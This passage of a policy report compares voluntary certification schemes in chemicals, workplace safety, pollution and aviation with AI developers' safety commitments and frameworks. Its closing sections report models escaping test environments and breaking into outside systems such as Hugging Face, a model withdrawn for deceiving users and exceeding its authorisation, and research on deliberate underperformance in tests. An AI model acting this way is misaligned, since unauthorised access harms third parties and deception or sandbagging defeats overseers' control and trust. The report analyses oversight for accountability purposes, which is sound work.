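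Changes in the law also reduced what certification could add. According to von Knebel, laws and regulations covered about 13% of the programme's content in its early years and about 75% by 2000. Non-members therefore had to do most of what the codes required, and government inspectors were already checking members on the same points. Even a good audit would then have had little left to improve, although stricter law would not in itself bias the comparison, since it applied to everyone.

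The timing could hide a real effect of certification. Firms had known since 2002 that it was coming, and a sensible manager would have fixed the worst problems before the auditors arrived. Any improvement before 2005 is counted in the period without certification, which makes certification look less useful.

Certification can also work by driving out careless members, but the accident study would largely miss this effect. The association refused to give Li and colleagues its membership lists for 2002 to 2004, so they assumed that firms listed in both 2001 and 2005 had stayed throughout. They removed from the later data any firms that had left in between. If the most careless firms left because they expected to fail an audit, the remaining members would be safer on average even if no plant changed its behaviour. That would help customers choosing a supplier, but not people living near the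 plants that had left.

Li and colleagues think facilities may already have been following the safety requirements out of self-interest. If so, certification added no pressure. This explanation fits the argument about why accidents fell in the early years, but it is harder to apply to pollution, where firms had less reason to act on their own and certification still made no visible difference.

Finally, the programme may have affected things that these studies did not measure. The codes also covered transport, emergency planning and advice to customers, and large companies taught smaller ones how to control toxic emissions. Von Knebel sees good reason to believe that the programme improved safety overall through such indirect routes. But what the smaller companies learned should eventually have lowered members' emissions relative to non-members', unless the knowledge spread to non-members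 just as quickly. A disaster on the scale of Bhopal is too rare for anyone to measure whether the programme made one less likely.

Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one firm's accident does to other firms in the industry grew after a major crisis and shrank after Responsible Care began. The programme may therefore have achieved what its founders most wanted, which was to stop the public from blaming every chemical company for one company's accident. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its industry's reputation by influencing public perception without fixing the problem, whereas fishermen who agree to limit their catch benefit only if there are more fish.

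### How far the record applies to AI developers

AI developers also share a reputation, and the companies that signed the White House Accord have a similar reason to act together. A scheme for them could reassure the public while Developer D still gives staff access to models that nobody has tested for hacking ability. Public confidence would then be a poor measure of whether the scheme works, and the report D files as a member, signed by its chief executive, would not be much better.

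The contrast between accidents and pollution suggests which promises D would keep without much checking. If an untested model might damage D's own network, D has a strong reason to run the test, and a reminder from its peers might be enough. If the likely victims are hospitals and banks, most of the harm falls on others, as it does with pollution. The hacking test protects both D and others, but D bears the whole loss from any delay to its new model. An outside check matters most where D's interest and the public's differ, which is also where the chemical certificates had no visible effect. This gives D's auditor another reason to compare test dates with access logs.

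Von Knebel draws several lessons for AI standards, and the studies support some of them better than others:

- Standards need frequent revision. The association let Responsible Care go stale in the late 1990s, by the account of one of its own staff, and then held strategic reviews in 2002 and 2009. AI developers could not wait that long between reviews.
- A scheme can start with fairly weak standards, because Responsible Care managed to tighten its own. This is true, but it took about 15 years to get from principles to compulsory certification, and the studies found no benefit from the tightening. Von Knebel also warns that weak standards may create a false sense of security.
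- A particularly responsible developer should lead, so that its habits spread to the others. Large chemical companies did lead and did share what they knew, yet members' emissions did not fall faster than other firms'.
- Liability for harm might be a strong incentive to take part. Some insurance brokers gave chemical firms discounts of up to 30% on environmental liability cover, depending on how fully they had implemented the programme. Such discounts would do more for safety if they depended on results, since implementation was something that members rated themselves.

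Von Knebel also suggests focusing on the few most influential developers, because power is much more concentrated in AI than in chemicals. Six companies can watch one another more closely than 160 can, and one company's refusal to take part is more noticeable. But expelling one of the six would damage the scheme more, so the threat of expulsion might be even less credible than it was among chemical firms.

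The small number of AI developers also makes a certification scheme for them harder to evaluate. Even 1,460 facilities were too few to settle whether certification reduced accidents. With six developers, no statistical method could separate the effect of a certificate from differences between the companies. Researchers would have to rely on detailed evidence about each company, such as how often it skipped a promised test before and after audits began.

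There is also no AI equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory. Chemical plants had to report their emissions to the government whether or not they belonged to the programme, and this reporting began before the programme did. Without it, the public would have had little evidence except the members' self-ratings and the fall in the industry's total emissions, and the programme would have looked like a success. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. To make one possible in AI, regulators would need to collect the same records from every large developer, whether or not it belonged to a scheme, and start before certification begins. For the hacking test, these records could be the date of each model's first test, the date staff first had access and any incident between those dates.

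## What certified firms did in other industries

Chemical accidents were too rare for researchers to tell whether certification reduced them. Workplace injuries and breaches of pollution rules are much more common, and firms can get certificates for managing both. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standards for these certificates mostly don't specify what results a firm must achieve.

A certificate can be useful to customers even if it doesn't change how firms behave. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, compare it to a college diploma. If able people find college easier, and employers pay graduates just enough to make the effort worthwhile for able people but not for others, a diploma identifies able workers even if they learned nothing. A certificate could identify safer suppliers in the same way. That would help a customer choose between two firms,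 but it would not achieve a government's goal of making every firm safer.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

The best evidence that certification changes conduct concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that later became the basis for ISO 45001. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for individual American workplaces. BSI's *Prioritizing people* puts the number of certified workplaces in the study at roughly 300. (BSI sells such certificates.)

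The standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To separate this from the effect of certification, Viswanathan and colleagues paired each certified workplace with an uncertified one that seemed about equally likely to seek a certificate (propensity score matching), then compared how the two groups changed over time. Certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

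Customers and governments need different figures, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ordinary workplaces have 10 cases a year, workplaces about to seek certification have 8, and certification reduces those 8 to 6.4. A customer who picks a certified supplier gets a workplace with 3.6 fewer cases than an ordinary one. Of those, 2 reflect the lower rate before certification, and only 1.6 come from certification itself, a 20% reduction. A government that made certification compulsory could hope for the same 20% reduction at the other workplaces, but might get less because firms forced to certify would probably put in less effort.

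Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure. If a company hires an ambitious safety manager who replaces dangerous machines and also applies for a certificate, the study may attribute any resulting drop in injuries to the certificate. Employers also supply the injury figures, so a firm that wants to look safe could leave some minor injuries unrecorded.

Other evidence partly supports the result. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability improved after certification at 211 publicly listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and where a fault in one step could spread quickly to the next. At three certified companies in Iran, injuries were not clearly lower in the years with a certificate, but three companies are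 too few to contradict the American findings.

### Compliance with pollution rules

Firms have a less obvious interest in complying with pollution law than in preventing injuries, which cost them money. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied whether certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, improved compliance. They used monthly government records from 2000 and 2001 of whether 3,709 American facilities were complying with air pollution law. By the end of 2001, 151 of the facilities were certified.

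Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified facilities 12.5%. These cannot both be simple averages, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all facilities. The gap is small, but the facilities that sought certificates were different to begin with. Those that had been out of compliance about half the time in the mid-1990s were almost twice as likely to become certified as those that had always or never complied. Larger facilities and those that inspectors visited more often were also more likely to become certified.

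After correcting for such differences, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they rounded to about 25 days a year. The standard error was 3.4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

The correction matters far more than the raw gap. It implies that certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without their certificates. To make the correction, Potoski and Prakash assumed that a facility's emissions affected its compliance only by making certification more or less attractive. They defend this by arguing that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not emission amounts. But a facility with high emissions may also have more equipment that can fail an inspection. They report that the result holds without this assumption, though the correction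 then relies on the statistical model having the right mathematical form. The study also counts a facility certified late in 2001 as certified for both years, so part of that facility's compliance record predates its certificate.

Even so, compliance is a good outcome to study, because the regulator judged it, not the facility or its auditor. ISO 14001 also requires only a commitment to compliance, not perfect compliance. Potoski and Prakash think certification works partly by teaching managers about rules they didn't know, and partly because outside audits make it harder to neglect the rules on purpose.

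Prakash and Potoski suggested the outside audit as a reason why ISO 14001 might succeed where Responsible Care had failed. Later evidence weakens this explanation, because compulsory audits made no visible difference to the emissions of Responsible Care's members. ISO 14001 members could still comply better with regulations even if audits don't reduce emissions, since a plant can fit the required filter, file every report on time and pollute as much as before. However, their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that ISO 14001 members on average pollute less as well as comply better.

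### Quality and information security

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied how companies and their workers fared under ISO 9001, a standard mainly about quality management rather than safety. It compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not, possibly because they prevented minor injuries but not the serious, expensive ones.

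ISO 9001 may therefore benefit a business without making its workers much safer. Similarly, a general AI management certificate could help a developer run its customer products well but do little to reduce the danger from its most capable models.

ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, is the closest of these standards to AI developers' own work, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed 125 certified companies in Germany about their motives, the obstacles they met and the effects they noticed. The survey can show why firms adopt the standard but not whether certification reduces break-ins, because it included no uncertified firms for comparison and the firms were judging their own investment.

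The evidence for security controls themselves is better. Israeli firms that adopted more controls were less likely to suffer a cyber incident, after a correction for the fact that many firms invest only after a breach. A certificate should reduce breaches if it makes firms adopt controls they would otherwise have left out, but not if it just documents controls they already had. Breaches are also hard to count. A certified firm with better monitoring may discover more of them than a careless competitor and so look less secure.

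### Decoupling

A firm can adopt a standard on paper and pass its audit while its daily practice stays the same. Researchers call this decoupling. It can make the average effect of a certificate look like zero even if the standard works for firms that use it.

Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that facilities certified to ISO 14001, taken together, did not differ significantly from uncertified ones in environmental performance. Facilities that had implemented the standard well did perform better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it badly did not. Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that the second group had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their management systems. Because both groups were certified, a customer could not have told them apart by the certificate alone.

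Good implementation may not have caused the better performance, because managers who care about pollution will probably implement the standard well and also reduce pollution in other ways. Selection can therefore bias comparisons among certified firms as well as comparisons between certified and uncertified firms.

Decoupling is not rare, even by firms' own accounts. *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* (Yin and Schmeidler, 2008) analysed 356 responses to a questionnaire sent to 3,196 American certificate holders. About 40% of the facilities had built the standard into their daily operations to a large extent. About 32% had done so only to a medium extent or less, including nearly 11% that had made little or no effort. Most respondents were environmental managers, who had good reason to make their systems look good,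 so the real share of neglected systems is probably higher.

Facilities that used the standard daily reported more improvement. Each extra point on the five-point scale for daily use was associated with about 0.2 points more improvement, also on a five-point scale. The link was stronger, at about 0.3 points, for facilities that set clear performance goals and measured progress towards them, which ISO 14001 leaves to the firm. These figures again come from the managers' own opinions. Yin and Schmeidler had wanted to use the federal register of toxic releases instead, but most respondents left blank the question needed to find their facilities in it.

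Most of the research on ISO 14001 has this weakness. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, screened 2,796 papers and reviewed the 94 that were relevant and sound enough. Of these, 81% measured environmental impact by people's perceptions, and only 14% used databases of environmental impacts. Only 17% dealt with the risk that people give answers that make them look good.

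| Outcome | Studies that found an improvement |
|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 14 of 14 |
| Energy and resource use | 12 of 13 |
| Image and relations with outsiders | 20 of 22 |
| Waste | 16 of 19 |
| Air pollution | 10 of 16 |
| Water contamination | 2 of 6 |

The results are less favourable for air and water pollution than for a firm's image. This may be partly because managers' claims about emissions can be checked against an official register, while no such register exists for reputation. The table also counts tiny and large improvements equally, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that found no effect. Boiral and colleagues regard the literature as too optimistic. Eleven of the studies reported superficial adoption, though most of the research did not look for such problems.

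### The fire at Ali Enterprises

Decoupling is most dangerous when people rely on a certificate for their physical safety. On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Many could not escape because exits were locked and windows had bars. About three weeks earlier, the factory had been certified to SA8000, a standard that covers health and safety as well as child labour, wages and working hours. RINA, an Italian certification body, issued the certificate after a local subcontractor carried out the audit.

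An SA8000 auditor is supposed to inspect the building and interview workers as well as read documents. A manager can easily hide some failures from such a visit by unlocking a door for the day and telling workers what to answer. Barred windows and a shortage of usable exits are much harder to hide, and an auditor could tell from them that people would struggle to leave the building. The auditors therefore either overlooked these problems or did not think them serious enough to refuse the certificate.

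A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, and sentenced two men to death. The arson does not explain why so many people were trapped.

RINA denied responsibility. Victims' families and labour groups filed a complaint against it under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. That procedure relies on mediation and cannot force a company to pay, and the complaint ended without a settlement. KiK, the German clothing chain that was the factory's main customer, agreed in 2016 to pay more than $5 million in compensation. A certifier that can expect to lose so little from a disastrous mistake has little financial reason to inspect exits more thoroughly.

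One fire cannot show how often SA8000 audits fail, since nobody would have written about the factory if it had not burned down. But a recent certificate from an established certifier did not guarantee even basic, visible precautions. The certifier had also used a subcontractor, so the firm named on the certificate was not the one that had visited the factory. A buyer of AI assurance should also ask who will do the audit, because few certification bodies employ many people who can judge a hacking test.

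### The airlines' safety audit

Airlines have a scheme with a much better reputation. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), their trade association, launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003 and later made it a condition of membership. Auditors check an airline's flight operations, maintenance, training and other work against a common set of standards, traditionally every two years. Airlines that pass appear on a public register, which airlines consult before selling seats on one another's flights.

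IATA regularly reports lower accident rates for airlines on the register than for other airlines. This comparison is useful to passengers, but it is weak evidence that the audit prevents accidents. Airlines on the register tend to be larger and have newer aircraft, and many come from countries with strict aviation authorities, so they would probably have fewer accidents even without the audit. An airline that fails its audit also drops off the register, so its later accidents are counted in the other group's rate.

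Chance can also produce large gaps. Suppose registered airlines make 25 million flights a year, others make 10 million, and both have a true rate of one accident per million flights. The others would average 10 accidents a year, typically varying by about √10, or 3. Their measured rate could easily be 0.7 one year and 1.3 the next with no change in safety. Pooling several years would reduce this problem but would not correct for selection.

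A better study would make use of IATA's decision to require the audit for membership. Some airlines had volunteered early, while others took the audit only to stay in IATA. Researchers could compare changes in the reluctant airlines' records with those at similar airlines outside IATA over the same years. Because accidents are so rare, it would be better to count common warning signs, such as unstable landing approaches or engine faults. Without such a study, it is reasonable to believe that the audit helps, but the accident rates do not prove it.

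### When certification goes with real change

Four conditions seem to separate the more successful schemes from the others. No study has varied them one at a time, so they are patterns in a small number of cases.

Certification appears to work better when someone can observe the outcome. Employers count injuries, and regulators record which plants break pollution law. A manager who sees these numbers get worse knows that the system is not working, even if its documents are in order. In Yin and Schmeidler's survey, the facilities that set goals and measured progress also reported the most improvement.

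Certification also works better when people already know what good practice is. Factory inspectors know that workers need an exit they can open, and airlines have learned from decades of accident investigations. Knowing good practice is not enough, since nobody applied that knowledge at the Karachi factory. For a developer's hacking test, people do not yet fully know what good practice is.

Government inspections may matter more than the certifier's visits. The facilities in Potoski and Prakash's study were all subject to air pollution law, and those that inspectors visited more often were more likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash explicitly do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the mandatory rules were weaker. Airlines also answer to national authorities that can ground them. This government oversight makes it harder to attribute a firm's good behaviour to its certificate,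 and suggests that certification is a poor replacement for government inspection.

Finally, customers need to check whether certified firms actually comply. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply based partly on what their customers wanted, whether those customers monitored them, and what sanctions they expected. Some firms apparently judged that nobody would check their compliance.

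Pressure from outsiders does not always help, however. Boiral and colleagues cite some studies in which it led firms to take ISO 14001 seriously and others in which it encouraged superficial adoption. The difference may lie in what outsiders ask for. A firm whose customer demands only a certificate has little reason to change more than it must to get one, but a certificate is not enough if the customer also asks for injury figures or visits the factory.

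Customers can do this only if they know what a certificate means and can find out what the auditor saw. The CDEI found that some sustainability certificates had achieved little because users did not recognise them. It also found that public reporting of harmful events can make a scheme more effective. In healthcare, for example, patients can sometimes look up outcomes and judge for themselves.

Customers are least likely to check a developer's promises about what it does with a model before the model goes on sale. They cannot see that stage, and they may not care about it, since they were not yet using the model.

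## What AI developers have done under each model

Leading AI developers first made joint safety promises to a government in 2023, and certificates for AI management systems came later. Outsiders know more about how developers have kept their promises than about what certification has changed, because the promises are public but auditors' reports are confidential.

### The White House commitments of 2023

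In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, share information about risks, report on what their models can do, and protect model weights (the files of numbers needed to run a model) from theft.

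*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of 480 decisions (75.6%), but two people guessing at yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at roughly 0.5.

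| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |
| **Average** | 53% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Wang and colleagues report the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits their other results. The commitment had three indicators and no company met all of them, so even if the five companies that scored above zero had each met two, the average would have been 10 out of 48, or 21%. Among the other commitments they single out, the weakest was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Eight companies scored zero on it, which is surprising because a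 reward works only if people know about it.

Some high scores are weak evidence of good safety practices. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them received their points despite making no models that produce such content. Every company reported what its models can do, but this also helps advertise the models.

The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights well, not disclose how, and score zero. But companies got credit for a constructive step even if they also did something that worked against it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because of a partnership with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

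The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. This would be a selection effect like the ones in the chemical industry. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, six months after making such commitments, on what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway.

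### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Twenty companies made more specific promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, explain what they would do if a model reached one, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

Eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework about 18 months after promising to, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai). SaferAI counted six such companies, but it scored only 12 published frameworks, which leaves eight signatories without one. This kind of breach is easy to establish because anyone can check whether a framework is public. But the promise was voluntary, so a company that broke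 it risked little more than criticism.

The companies that published frameworks took on quite different obligations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the frameworks differ in their thresholds, how often developers test their models, how much safety margin they leave, and how drastically they would respond to danger. One developer might delete a dangerous model's weights, while another would only pause development. Several developers extended their frameworks in 2025, for example to cover manipulation and models that copy themselves, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. They argue that unless a developer publishes a log of changes with reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible changes from backsliding.

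### Missed deadlines and disputed breaches

Anthropic does keep such a log for its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the entry for October 2024, Anthropic (2026) lists where it had fallen short of the first version:

- It finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the tests that the policy named without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do.
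- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all of these breaches posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. The late tests are the clearest breach but probably the least important. The missing techniques matter more because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe, and an outsider could hardly have discovered them if Anthropic had not admitted them. The list is a good example of honest self-assessment, but Anthropic itself found the breaches, judged how serious they were and rewrote the rule.

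xAI, with Grok 4, was not the only developer to publish safety documentation late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it weeks later. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. That same week it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. D's promise has the same weakness as long as nobody has defined a "new model".

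It is also hard to judge whether a developer has kept a promise if it changes the promise shortly before it is due. In May 2025, Anthropic began to apply its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes a security standard. That month it also amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been a reasonable correction to an unrealistic standard, but because of the timing, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the original one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains more generally that the company changed its requirements somewhat when they became inconvenient.

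### Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then promises. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards, or pause if it could not do so in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the earlier versions with the rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026.

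| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards are not ready** | An implied promise to pause | No promise to pause |
| **Protecting weights from theft by states** | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| **Models that automate AI research** | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, at which Anthropic pursues a list of goals |
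| **Hacking** | A capability "under active assessment" | No mention |
| **Future plans** | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |
| **Reporting** | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall risk |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Its Risk Reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but it did not start reviewing the substance of every Risk Report. Under version 3.0 of the policy, a report needed outside review only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had removed a significant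 part of the text.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels, since the research organisation RAND considers its own strictest security level impossible at present. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

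Competition was behind much of this. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise.

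The promise was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, who had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, first reacted badly to the rewrite but came to see it more positively. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that nobody would carry out. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold with burdensome requirements. They remain worried that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

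This is a strong argument for replacing the promise to pause, but the promise was easier for outsiders to check. An assessor could have shown that Anthropic had broken it by finding that training had continued. It is much harder to show that a company has made too little progress towards its own goals. Anthropic met one Roadmap goal, to launch ambitious research projects on security, within six weeks of publishing the new policy. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones, which is an improvement because launching a project is easier than achieving anything with it.

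Anthropic has also tightened some of the new provisions. Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, the fifth version of the year, so an assessor must check which version applied on the day of an alleged breach.

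### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI changed its framework for similar reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. The April 2025 revision has two main risk levels, High and Critical, and allows OpenAI to release a model rated High with sufficient safeguards.

OpenAI's revised framework no longer covers persuasion, which the company said it would handle through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so under the old rule they were one level away from a ban on release. OpenAI also added research areas, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, and promised more detailed reports on its safeguards.

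OpenAI may now also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune interpreted the clause as covering even critical-risk models.

The conditions make the clause less dangerous, but a promise that depends on competitors can lapse easily. If D may skip its hacking test once any of five rivals has done so, and each rival independently has a 10% chance of skipping it in a given year, the chance that D is still bound by its promise at the end of the year is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the rivals have similar clauses, one company that skips the test can release all the others from their promises. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative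 to competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Astra, a model it was preparing for release, seemed close to the Critical level for hacking, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI made new monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning. The monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing required (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI also paused this reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It said the changes were part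 of a wider tightening and not only a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The missing monitoring may not have violated OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's 2025 summary, the framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached it. A company can therefore keep its promise and still have a serious incident if the promise takes effect too late. A rater who checked only whether OpenAI followed its framework might have found nothing wrong.

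Ratings of frameworks can also miss changes in staffing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI could have lost some of its ability to carry out its framework without changing the framework's text.

In October 2026, despite competitive pressure, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond what they had authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi points out that OpenAI lost relatively little by skipping a version, since the predecessor was less than a month old. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers would have disliked being misled. Even so, it cancelled the release while Anthropic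 had what thezvi considers a clear lead. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a joint standards body for early 2027, which might reduce the competitive disadvantage any one of them faces from being careful.

### What changed when frameworks became law

In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the framework would address the legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary account of best practice. OpenAI (2026) made a similar division in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its duties in California and the EU.

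Anthropic says that much of its compliance framework describes what it was already doing. The law now lets California fine developers that break their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Anthropic argued that, under the law, developers could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as competition grew.

That protection covers only what is in the legal document. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. The rewrite also removed all references to hacking, which the compliance framework covers. The compliance framework is therefore the first place to check whether California could enforce a promise like D's. The voluntary policy may be more ambitious, but it is easier to change.

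### Certified developers and the testing incidents of 2026

Several large developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In its announcement, Anthropic described the certificate as further assurance to its partners and the public, and listed policies, testing and oversight that it already had. It did not name any practice that had changed because of certification. That may be because a developer seeks a certificate mainly to prove to customers what it already does, and the audit may still have found problems to correct.

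In the summer of 2026, three developers disclosed that their models had reached other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face in July and three more incidents days later. It paused its testing while it improved the isolation of its test environments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing*. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its test runs and found that models had entered the systems of three organisations, in cases going back to April. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reports that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic later raised its count to four cases. Meta disclosed an incident in August.

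*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) explains that configuration errors had given Anthropic's and Meta's models access to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way out of the test environment. A management system should be able to prevent a configuration error, for example by requiring a named person to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed. It offers less protection against a model that can do things its developer did not expect.

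Anthropic and Meta used the same outside testing company, Irregular, which told Reuters that both had suffered from the same problem. Anthropic attributed its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Outside testers can thus introduce risks as well as find them, and a single mistake by a popular tester can affect several developers. An auditor looking at D should ask whether the developer or the tester is responsible for sealing the test environment, and who checks that it is sealed.

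The announcement does not specify the scope of Anthropic's certificate, so it is unclear whether the certificate covered this practice. If the scope includes model testing, unclear responsibility for the test environment could be a nonconformity under ISO/IEC 42001, which has controls for dealing with suppliers. If the scope includes only the products that customers use, the failure was outside the certificate. The same question applies to OpenAI. Meta is not among the certificate holders that CEPA lists, so the incidents involved companies with and without certificates.

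Even an auditor with the right scope could easily have missed the incidents. If each of Anthropic's three cases was a single run, an auditor who read 100 of the 141,000 runs at random would have had about a 0.2% chance of finding any of them. Checking whether the test environments could reach the internet would have been far more effective.

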